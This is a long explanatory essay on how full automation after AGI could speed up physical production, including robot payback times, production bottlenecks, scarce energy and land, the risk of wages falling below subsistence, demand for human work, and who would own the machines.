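Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such fast growth. In the mix that would grow fastest, machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Most existing capital is in things like homes, shops and hospitals, which people still need and which wouldn't help much in making machine tools.

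The two-industry country shows how this slows the start. Suppose the 90 smelting machines can't assemble anything, so every new machine goes into assembly. The country then needs about eleven months to reach the right mix. Its stock of machines grows by 37% in that time, compared with 87% if it had started with the right mix.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the same adjustment for 71 US industries, starting from full automation and keeping consumption at or above today's level. He measures progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. Under his more plausible combinations of saving and construction delays, energy output takes about four to five years to double, and the second doubling takes roughly half as long. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

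The economy could grow quickly even if people saved little. If they consumed 80% of output, energy production would double in under six years, assuming round-the-clock operation and no construction delays. In a simpler version of the model, investing 0.1% of GDP a year in a self-reproducing sector would double the whole economy's output in about twelve years.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for steel, machinery and construction workers. Life during the transition might therefore not feel like abundance. Factories might even hire more people for a while, since each extra machine would be so valuable.

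One reader of the study objected that the most advanced chips could be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but admitted that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping these chips with a larger industry. This is a serious gap, because an average for all chipmaking can't show how long it takes to get one essential machine from its only supplier.

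### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, predicts that physical production will speed up before robots can replace people. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. Someone assembling a pump might wear a camera and get instructions through an earpiece, while other AI systems reorganise the factory. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work and build more robots. In the third, microscopic machines build things out of tiny parts, which could be much faster because small things take less time to make.

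They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers becoming twice as productive, firms three times as well run, and the manual workforce doubling as office workers move into it. This is probably too optimistic. Twice as many manual workers would need more machines, which take time to build. The threefold gain from better management also looks high next to Binder's data. The best tenth of US plants get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could fix.

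For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double. The first starts from US manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Running factories at night and having AI manage them could cut this to a year or less. The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing the work of six ordinary workers would bring in $240,000 a year, covering its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and slow to build, then reduce it to about a year because AI would also do the office work.

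Their conclusion is less precise than these numbers, since the main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year but the appendix ends with "a few years". Their estimate also adds little independent support to Binder's, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. The estimate covers only manufacturing and leaves out the power plants and mines that manufacturers depend on.

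Davidson and Hadshar expect doublings to get faster as robot makers learn from experience. In related industries, production typically has to double between one and five times before costs halve. If the first three doublings of the number of robots take a year each, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, nine doublings take just over five years and multiply the number of robots by 512. Davidson and Hadshar also compare machines with fruit flies and rats, and suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. Reaching those speeds depends on technology nobody has built, so the estimates for the second stage are a much better guide to the first years of full automation.

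### The six-week payback

To show how cheap robot labour could be, Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot saves its own price after 1,000 hours, which is just under six weeks if it never stops.

The arithmetic is correct, but an employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the robot has to cover the shifts of a little more than four people, working as fast as each of them. If the factory has only enough work for one shift, the payback takes six months. The example also leaves out compute. A robot that needed a whole H100 would cost another $2.74 an hour at October's rents, which would add only about four days to the payback.

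A robot like this would transform wages as well as growth. If it lost 20% of its value each year, its owner paid 10% interest and it worked 7,000 hours a year, the body would cost about $1.30 an hour. Compute would bring the total to around $4 an hour, before electricity and repairs. People doing the same physical work could not expect to earn much more than that.

### Humanoid robots at work in 2026

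Existing robots are slower than this and work far fewer hours. BMW tested a humanoid robot, Figure 02, at its South Carolina plant for eleven months, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 metal parts, or about one every 50 seconds. It did nothing else, and people nearby dealt with anything unexpected. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that the next model, Figure 03, arrived in June 2026 to sort mixed parts onto trolleys. BMW's head of logistics told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans" but improving quickly, according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

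At a Chinese bearing factory, Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. After some 15,000 practice grasps, the robots succeed more than 98% of the time. At one part every 40 seconds, a 2% failure rate would mean almost two failures an hour. About a dozen robots handled 60,000 parts in a year and ran for around 1,000 hours. At their usual speed, 60,000 parts take 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all of them, an average of fewer than 100 hours each.

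Humanoid robot prices range widely. Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, sells its R1 from 26,900 yuan ($3,968), and industrial models start below 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), according to ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). The Kuavo series sold for about $45,000 on average in 2025. A complete system for a factory costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study cited by Centrum.cz.

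Self-reproduction depends on what robots cost to make, and falling prices can exaggerate how much that cost has dropped. Unitree's average price fell by 72% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, but its average production cost fell by only 15%, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200 yuan (about $9,000). Most of the price cut came out of its margin. Unitree's production cost is still well below Binder's $30,000, although many of its models are too small or weak for factory work. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000 for a typical humanoid.

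The table repeats Binder's calculation with more realistic numbers. It keeps his assumed wage of $30 an hour, which is much more than most Chinese factory workers earn, and ignores repairs and supervision. The 1,360 hours a year match BMW's test.

| Price of robot or system | Pace compared with a person | Hours worked a year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 100% | 8,760 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 6 months |
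| $45,000 | 40% | 8,760 | 5 months |
| $45,000 | 40% | 1,360 | 2.8 years |
| $100,000 | 40% | 1,360 | 6 years |

According to Centrum.cz, nobody has publicly documented how long a humanoid robot on a factory line takes to pay for itself. Manufacturers mostly report how many robots they have shipped and how long the robots have run. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* reports that one manufacturer, Agibot, has proposed multiplying a robot's working hours by its output as a fraction of a benchmark for the task. If the benchmark were a skilled worker, the Kuavo robots' 1,000 hours would count as about 400.

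### How many robots factories could build

Even the number of robots shipped is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted about 19,100 humanoids worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), and another counted more than 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). By either of the two lower counts, shipments roughly tripled or quadrupled in a year.

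Company plans are an even worse guide. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. But it shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

If robots became useful enough for demand to soar, production could grow very fast. The world makes 135 billion kilograms of cars each year. If factories could turn half of that capacity over to 80-kilogram robots, they could make more than 800 million a year, according to a rough calculation in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*. But a calculation based on weight doesn't account for scarce parts. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 *reducers*, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. *How Fast Could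 Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world's current output of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to make many more reducers if demand rises. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. These estimates assume human engineers and workers, so they describe the period before robots build robots. Binder's figure of 20 million robots by the fourth year is broadly compatible with them, though towards the optimistic end.

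### If one task in twenty stays manual

Binder makes a good case that production could grow rapidly even if robots still couldn't do everything. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then.

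The reply works only if people can move to the remaining work. If that work needed a skill that takes ten years to learn, output would be limited by the number of people who already had it. The share of manual work also makes a large difference. If one task in five were manual, production could grow only fivefold before running short of workers, which would take a little over two years. After that, growth would be slow until somebody automated those tasks, as with the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe.

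City News Service reports that the car industry doesn't expect humanoids to fit wiring, weld, paint or polish for at least another eight years. Specialised robots already weld and paint in many factories, so the delay in those tasks matters little. Fitting wiring is a better test of humanoids because wires are flexible and hard to handle.

### Adoption, regulation and customers

Slow adoption casts more doubt on the timing than on the eventual outcome. Binder argues that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years matter a great deal to a worker or government trying to prepare. Companies' plans suggest the change will be gradual at first. Hyundai intends to put its Atlas robots to work from 2028, and Samsung aims to fully or almost fully automate its factories by 2030.

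Regulation could hold robots back much longer. 80,000 Hours notes that people may demand better-than-human safety, as they do from self-driving cars, and that a backlash could get robots banned from many kinds of work. Binder doubts that any ban would last, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and could make far more weapons. He adds that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but this underestimates how few places make the parts. Chinese companies shipped 97% of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could slow everybody else down by restricting exports. Those governments would need to agree, though, and each would be tempted to keep building.

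Growth also depends on demand for the output. One reader of Binder's study asked who would buy a car every other day. Demand isn't much of a problem for the first few doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people without wages can't buy what they want unless they have some other income. Without enough customers, growth would depend on owners and governments wanting more machines for their own purposes, such as competing with one another. The growth equation describes how fast machines could multiply, not whether anyone would choose to build them that fast. A note accompanying Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly criticises his work for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

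### Why GDP would grow more slowly than physical output

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, which adds up goods and services at their prices. If machines become very good at making something, its price falls, and further increases in its quantity add less to GDP.

Suppose people spend $100 on manufactured goods and $100 on haircuts, concerts and other services from people. Machines then produce ten times as many goods, and each costs a tenth as much, while the quantity and price of services stay the same. At the old prices, output rises from $200 to $1,100, or 5.5-fold. At the new prices, it rises from $110 to $200, or 1.8-fold. US statisticians use the geometric mean of two such measures, which here is about 3.2. If the quantity of goods doubled every year and half of spending still went to services from people, GDP would grow by about 41% a year instead of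 100%.

That would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown. But economists who predict modest GDP growth and engineers who predict an explosion in production may disagree less than they appear to, particularly if people spend a growing share of their income on things that machines can't make more of.

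## What stays scarce: energy, land and work people want from people

When one input to production becomes plentiful, income tends to move to whatever producers need alongside it and can't quickly get more of. Take a town with 100 factory sites, each with room for one crew of robots. A crew produces $100,000 of goods a year and costs $10,000 a year to keep running. While the town has 50 crews, half the sites stand empty, so landlords can't charge much, and the robots' owners keep most of the $90,000 left after upkeep. If robots become so cheap that the town has 200 crews, half of them have nowhere to work. Their owners bid for sites until the rent reaches about $90,000 a year, and a crew earns little more than its upkeep. The town now produces twice as much, but the landlords get nearly all the profit.

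The landlords benefit only until somebody creates more sites or fits two crews onto one. In an automated economy, electricity, chip plants, land, minerals or people's time could be scarce in the same way. They differ mainly in how long it takes to expand or replace them.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That brings the total to about 485 TWh, or 1.7% of the world's electricity. Use by data centres built for AI rose by 50%, according to BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025*. But data centres caused about a twelfth of that year's growth in electricity use. Air conditioners, heat pumps, appliances and factories contributed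 more.

The shortage of electricity is mostly local. A large data centre needs hundreds of megawatts at one site, and building the equipment to supply it takes years. A chip company can double its output in much less time than a utility takes to build a power line. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with timelines of up to six years.

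Higher electricity prices alone wouldn't stop AI companies from running their chips. In the earlier calculation for a B200 chip, electricity made up 14 cents of an hourly cost of $3.86, so a tenfold rise in its price would raise the hourly cost by only a third. At the November 2026 rent of $9.52 an hour, an owner who already had the chip could pay about $5.50 per kilowatt-hour, 66 times the price assumed there, before it made sense to switch the chip off. Few households or factories could match that. Regulated prices and long contracts keep most customers from having to bid against AI companies, so shortages often lead to longer waits instead. Fuel costs can still raise everybody's bills. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets and pushed up generation costs in many regions.

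Electricity could, however, slow the growth of compute. The IEA expects data centres' total electricity use to double by 2030, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that use by AI data centres will triple. If AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be nearly 120 times as large after five years. Even if chips did twice as much computing per kilowatt-hour every two years, three times the electricity would support only about 17 times as much compute, or growth of about 1.8-fold a year. At that pace, labour's maximum share would take about 21 years to fall to 1%, rather than the 12.5 calculated earlier. The forecast may be too low, and the IEA sees room for faster growth after 2030 if investment relieves the bottlenecks.

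Full automation would also speed up power plant construction, but Binder estimates that US electricity generation would still take about four years to double at first, which is growth of about 19% a year. The IEA forecasts that world electricity use will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, a pace at which it would double in about 19 years.

### Why energy is both a resource and capital

The price of electricity covers both equipment that people can build, such as turbines, solar panels and power lines, and resources they can't make, such as sunlight, natural gas and the land under a power plant. Cheap robots would change how much of the price goes to each.

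Imagine a hectare of solar panels that produces 800,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The equipment costs $32,000 a year, and the land rents for $800. The electricity therefore costs 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the landowner gets about 2% of that. Robots then cut the cost of the equipment by 90%, to $3,200, and the rush to build solar farms raises the rent tenfold, to $8,000. The electricity now costs only 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the landowner gets 71% of the price.

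Investment can fix an energy shortage caused by a lack of capital goods, but not one caused by a lack of land or fuel, which may come later. Binder expects oil to run short first, with cheap reserves gone once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but their effect on the climate limits how much people should burn. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still grow, but at today's costs it would take closer to two years than one to double.

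### Why owners of natural resources receive so little now

Eden and Kuruc (2024) estimate in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* that less than 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources. They count fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. They don't count urban land, so their estimate leaves out the rent a bakery pays for its corner site.

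The share has shown no trend since 1970, even though the world's population has doubled and its stock of machines and buildings has grown faster than its use of resources. If resources were very hard to replace, their growing scarcity relative to everything else should have raised their owners' share. Eden and Kuruc use a formula like the earlier one for capital and labour:

resource income ÷ other income = constant × (resources ÷ labour and capital)^((σ−1)/σ)

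Here σ measures how easily labour and capital together can replace natural resources. If the ratio on the right falls while the share on the left stays constant, σ must be close to 1. People have found substitutes often enough to keep resource owners from gaining. They moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar, and learned to grow more food on less land.

Trammell and Patel therefore expect natural resources' share of income to stay low for a long time. Even if the poorest countries owned all these resources, they write, it would probably be a long time before those countries received more than 5% of world income. Minerals also seem unlikely to hold back growth soon. According to Binder, mining makes up about 1% of output, so a fivefold increase in its costs would raise total costs by only about 4%.

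But Trammell and Patel think the share would presumably rise to 100% if the world approached the limits of technology and filled up with solar panels and robot factories. Nobody could then invent a way to use less land or energy. Machines could make everything else, and competition would push the price of a machine down to the cost of the resources needed to build and run it, so only the owners of those resources would earn a profit.

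"A long time" could mean fairly few years if growth is fast enough. Assume that land receives an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square metre and that panels turn a fifth of it into electricity. Covering all the land on Earth would then produce about 1,600 times today's electricity, which is fewer than eleven doublings. At one doubling every two years, the economy would reach this limit in just over two decades, and people would object to the panels long before then. Better technology could postpone the problem by getting more out of each kilowatt-hour, and some industry could move into space. Eden and Kuruc warn that their method is less reliable far from historical conditions. Their paper concerns human populations of roughly today's size, so it is little guide to an economy with a thousand times as many machines.

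### How wages could fall below subsistence

For thousands of years, scarce farmland kept most people poor. When the population grew, each worker had less land, and wages fell back towards subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that machines which can do all human work could bring this problem back, and that this time wages could fall below subsistence.

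He starts with a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Suppose output is Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. A is technology, L is labour (including AI that does the same work), K is other capital, and W is land or anything else that investment can't expand. If L and K both double while A and W stay the same, output less than doubles, and each worker adds less than before. In general, when L and K grow by a factor of n, wages change by a factor of n^(−c).

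With c at 5%, the effect is surprisingly weak. The function also assumes that σ is 1, so the table adds a case in which resources are harder to replace. Wages start at 100, and technology doesn't improve.

| Labour and capital, relative to resources | Resource share (σ = 1) | Wage (σ = 1) | Resource share (σ = 0.5) | Wage (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| 10 times | 5% | 89 | 34% | 48 |
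| 100 times | 5% | 79 | 84% | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 5% | 71 | 98% | 0.04 |

If σ stays at 1, better technology has to raise productivity by only 41% to cancel the effect of a thousandfold expansion. If σ is 0.5, wages fall almost to zero. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if resources become much harder to replace than they have been since 1970, or start with a far larger share of income.

In the σ = 0.5 column, machines' earnings fall as steeply as wages, so their owners would stop building more long before the last row. From this, Barnett derives a new minimum wage equal to the cost of maintaining a machine that does the same work. People would earn that amount, which could be less than it costs to feed a person.

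The solar farm shows how large the difference might be. Suppose a hectare can either feed five people or produce 800,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A robot that draws one kilowatt around the clock, including its computing, uses about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year, so the hectare could power about 90 robots. If each robot works as fast as a person and never stops, it covers the shifts of about four people, so the 90 robots do the work of 360. Suppose also that robots and panels have become so cheap that land is the only real cost left. A robot then earns the rent on a ninetieth of a hectare, and a person, who does a quarter as much work, earns a quarter of that. But growing the person's food takes a fifth of a hectare, so that food costs about 70 times the person's wage.

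That is an extreme case. Today a robot or a solar panel costs far more than the land it occupies. Barnett also expects new technology to outweigh scarce land for many years, since a larger population of AI researchers would produce more inventions. But he argues that inventions can't keep raising productivity forever. Growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

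Wages could also fall sooner if AI workers multiply faster than factories, roads and railways, because there may not be enough equipment to go around and an extra worker would then add little. Investment would eventually fix this, but perhaps not quickly enough for people who need to pay rent. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These are personal estimates rather than results from the model, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people.

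Comparative advantage doesn't prevent such a fall. It ensures that trade between people and machines can bring gains, but those gains could be worth less than a day's food. Restrepo's argument about average wages doesn't rule out a fall either, because it fails when land is scarce.

People with income besides wages could still live well. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, partly because people also have investment income. The owner of the hectare in the example could eat from a fifth of it and rent out the rest, but people who owned nothing would depend on the government or charity.

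### Chip plants and the countries that host them

Companies can build more chip plants, but slowly. The IEA lists memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one component, among the bottlenecks. Other steps depend on Taiwan's TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

A temporary shortage can be very profitable. For example, a $20 billion chip plant might normally earn $4 billion a year, just enough to cover its costs and a fair return. If chips run short, it might earn $12 billion a year until competitors finish their own plants four years later. The extra $32 billion would be more than the plant cost to build. Economists call this extra income a *quasi-rent*. It resembles the rent on a corner site, except that it eventually ends because high profits attract new plants.

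Owners can also refuse to sell, and governments can stop them from selling abroad. The Netherlands and Taiwan matter to AI far more than their populations would suggest. The United States has leverage over chip designs and AI models, and Binder mentions that the US government briefly placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Energy can give a country a similar role. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil rather than their workforce.

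This kind of leverage weakens when a government uses it, because a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to build its own plants. AI that can do engineering would shorten the time this takes, but even a short delay can have lasting effects. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If a cutoff stopped a country's growth for four years, it would produce one-sixteenth as much as a rival that started level and kept growing, and it would stay that far behind even if it then grew just as fast.

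Binder expects machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, to be among the first things to run short after AGI, because a rapid build-up of robots would require many more than the world has. Their makers could then briefly earn the kind of profits Nvidia earns now.

### Whether "capital" is too broad a category

If profits can move from chip designers to memory makers and then to makers of transformers or lathes, saying that income goes to "capital" may seem misleading. A bakery oven and a chip plant are both capital goods, but only the chip plant gives its owner any hold over the AI industry. Some critics conclude that the category will become useless and that future inequality will depend on who controls each bottleneck.

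Owners of capital won't all do well. In the town with 100 sites, somebody who owned only robots would have lost nearly everything when robots became plentiful, even though the town was richer than ever. In a milder example from autumn 2026, investors marked down indebted companies that rent out chips even as chip rents rose. If the final bottleneck is land, income goes to landowners rather than owners of capital, since capital is something people have made and land isn't.

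The broad category of capital, which includes both robots and sites, is still useful for asking how much income goes to workers, because money that goes to the owners of either doesn't go to wages. It also makes sense for anyone who owns the same share of everything. A person with 1% of the robots and 1% of the sites would receive 1% of the profits both before and after robots became cheap. The category is much less useful for predicting which owners get rich.

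### Why a mild taste for human work could be enough

People could be the scarcest input. An audience may want a human singer even if a robot sings just as well, and a patient may want bad news from a human doctor. Some of these jobs fall into the category Restrepo calls supplementary work, which doesn't hold back growth in his model. But people could still spend a large part of their money on them.

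In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how little it takes, with this formula for a person's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L is the amount of human performance. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human performance can add at most one more. A person could have a good life without any human performance. But K can grow without limit, while there is never more than about one worker per person.

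The price of each thing reflects how much people want one more unit of it. L is 1 throughout the table, so one more unit of human performance is always worth 0.37.

| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit of them | Share of spending that goes to human performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

As machine-made goods become more plentiful, people run out of uses for them. Past a certain point, doubling their quantity cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls. A larger share of spending then goes to work people want from other people, such as a singer's performance, even if the singer hasn't improved, because people have little else that they still want.

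Human performance is also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, anyone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none of it, while the richest people spend close to five-sixths of their money on it. Trammell explains that many growth models can't show either effect because they combine everything the economy makes into a single "output" and assume that people spend their money in the same proportions however rich they are.

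### What people pay for a person

The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks many people will stay employed in jobs where customers value the human who provides the service. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls this part of the economy the *relational sector*. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and the arts.

Imas begins his historical argument with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. So if AI makes people richer, the next shifts would probably depend mostly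 on what richer people want.

Spending data suggest that richer households want more work done by people. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) finds that, across all consumer spending, households with higher incomes devote a larger share of their spending to labour-intensive goods and services.

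Imas and his colleagues also ran experiments to test whether people care about human involvement for its own sake. In one, people bid for art prints. A print made by a human gained 44% in value if it was the only copy, compared with 21% for a print made by AI. In another, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that randomly chosen others would not be allowed to buy it. Imas concludes that people want things partly because others can't have them, a desire that more production can't satisfy. He also concludes that AI makes a product seem easy to copy.

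The experiments are evidence, but art is an unusually favourable case. Buyers of a print often care who made it, whereas hospital patients may care more about whether the nurse notices a problem in time. The spending data are also limited, since rich people today hire tutors and cooks partly because no machine can do those jobs well. Imas notes that relational industries employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, close to a third of all workers, but their customers have never been able to choose an equally good machine instead.

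He acknowledges the gap. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he told Patel that nobody yet has data on how much more people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service, and he called for surveys to collect it. A doctor's job might survive with most of its tasks automated if patients would pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis. His claim about the whole economy is also modest. He writes that labour's share of income may well fall, as long as relational work remains a substantial part of the economy.

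Starbucks is his example of a company that went too far with automation. It tried to make its cafés more efficient with machines and fewer staff. It is now hiring more baristas per shop because customers stayed longer when they had handwritten notes on their cups and comfortable seats, though the seats don't require a human.

### Trammell's reasons for doubt

Trammell takes the argument for human work seriously but thinks such work will probably only slow the fall in labour's share of income. One reason is that people could also spend their money on other things in limited supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and patented inventions. Scarce things like these start with a share of the economy similar to that of human work people value for its own sake. According to the Forethought essay, mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages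 in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

People may also never get enough of some things that machines provide. If two companies suing each other both double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but whichever cut back alone would fall behind. Weapons, cybersecurity and advertising can work the same way. Some people might also spend any amount on living longer or helping others. Even one person who always wanted more of these things could in principle push capital's share of income towards 100%.

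Human work also takes up the customer's time, which could be spent on something else. If an hour with a human comedian gives 1 unit of pleasure and an hour of machine-made entertainment gives 0.8, people will pay for the comedian. If machine-made entertainment improves to 1.2, they won't go to the comedian's show even if it's free. Trammell compares this with riders who prefer a driverless Waymo and wouldn't take an Uber at any price. The same reasoning applies to appetite, since every meal from a human chef replaces another meal.

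His most important objection is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share of income spent on singers is still close to zero. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept developing new drinks. In the formula, invention keeps raising the 10, so people don't run out of uses for machine-made goods.

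Hubmer found that growth shifted spending towards labour-intensive goods, but new technology had a larger effect in the opposite direction, and the US labour share fell. Imas takes this as a sign that the demand for human work is real, even if other forces are stronger, while Trammell thinks it suggests that the effect of technology tends to be larger.

They also disagree about what counts as human work. Imas considers singers a misleading example, because care, education and hospitality are far larger and have grown as countries became richer. This is a fair criticism of the Mongolian story, but jobs such as nursing and teaching grew while only people could do them. Their growth doesn't show what would happen once machines could do them too.

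Computing offers some evidence that people can run out of uses for what machines provide. The world now has vastly more transistors, yet Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Each new batch of transistors was worth so much less than the last that total spending grew more slowly than the economy. AI may have changed that. Patel says an H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips were available, because smarter models had made computing more valuable.

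Laws could protect some human jobs regardless of what customers prefer. Courts could require human judges and jurors, and licensing rules could require a human lawyer's signature on contracts. Trammell regards such rules as transitional, because countries with AI-run institutions might become more efficient and outcompete the rest. But such transitions can take generations, and voters may value having a human judge more than efficiency.

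Human work also needs customers with money. Patel observes that machines don't buy coffee from baristas, so money people spend on machine-made goods returns to human workers only if the machines' owners spend it on human work. If workers spend half their wages on other people's work, while owners spend 10% of their income on human work and the rest on machine-made goods and more machines, wages settle at a sixth of total income. If the owners spend only 1% on human work, wages fall to 2% of total income. But if everyone owned a share of the machines and half of all income was spent on human work, wages would be half of total income.

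## Who would own the machines, and whether money would still matter

An automated economy would spread its income widely if everyone owned a share of the machines, but ownership today is far from even. Suppose a hundred American households receive a total of $1,000 in dividends from public companies, and own shares in the same pattern as the whole country did in 2023. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest household gets $540, the next nine about $43 each, the next forty $1.50 each, and the poorest fifty 20 cents each.

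In an essay that became a chapter of The Intelligence Curse, Rudolf Laine, who publishes as L Rudolf L, argues that after AGI money will buy more than ever, while people who have only their work to offer will lose most of their chances to rise. He disagrees with some people who expect AGI to bring enormous wealth and think money won't matter by then.

### What money can buy when talent can be copied

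Laine starts by observing that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. A rich person can order a machine, but exceptional people are rare, and it takes talent in the same field to recognise them. Many also care more about their own project than about salary. Investors give large sums to the founders of small companies because they can't get the same results by hiring staff themselves.

AI removes most of these obstacles because a buyer can copy it. Suppose an AI as good as a star researcher could run on a single H100 chip. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, each copy would cost about $24,000 a year. The $10 million that a human star might turn down would pay for more than 400 copies for a year.

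A competitor with $100 million could run more than 4,000 copies of the AI. Once everyone can buy the same talent, whoever has the larger budget gets more done. Laine concludes that people who are rich when such AI arrives will have a lasting advantage.

Laine also thinks the usual ways to rise from nothing would close. An investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups instead of looking for human founders. Human scientists might be displaced early, because AI learns fast wherever it can check its answers. Keynes and Hayek were influential partly because few people could do what they did, but AI could produce any number of rival ideologies. Politics would probably stay open the longest, since voters are likely to want a human. Laine fears a society in which people hold power because a relative once worked at a company like OpenAI.

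The argument depends on the best AI being for sale. A company that built the star researcher could keep all the copies for itself, and a good relationship with that company might then be worth more than $100 million. Cheap talent can also make results less valuable. If fifty laboratories each buy 400 copies and make the same discovery in the same month, none of them gains much over the others.

Laine's main claim in the essay is that if machines do the work, institutions have less reason to look after humans in general, including those with decent savings. He has complained that many readers took the essay as advice on saving, or as a worry about the gap between rich and poor. That gap is a separate problem, and dividing the machines equally would solve it without giving institutions more reason to look after people.

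### Whether there would still be prices

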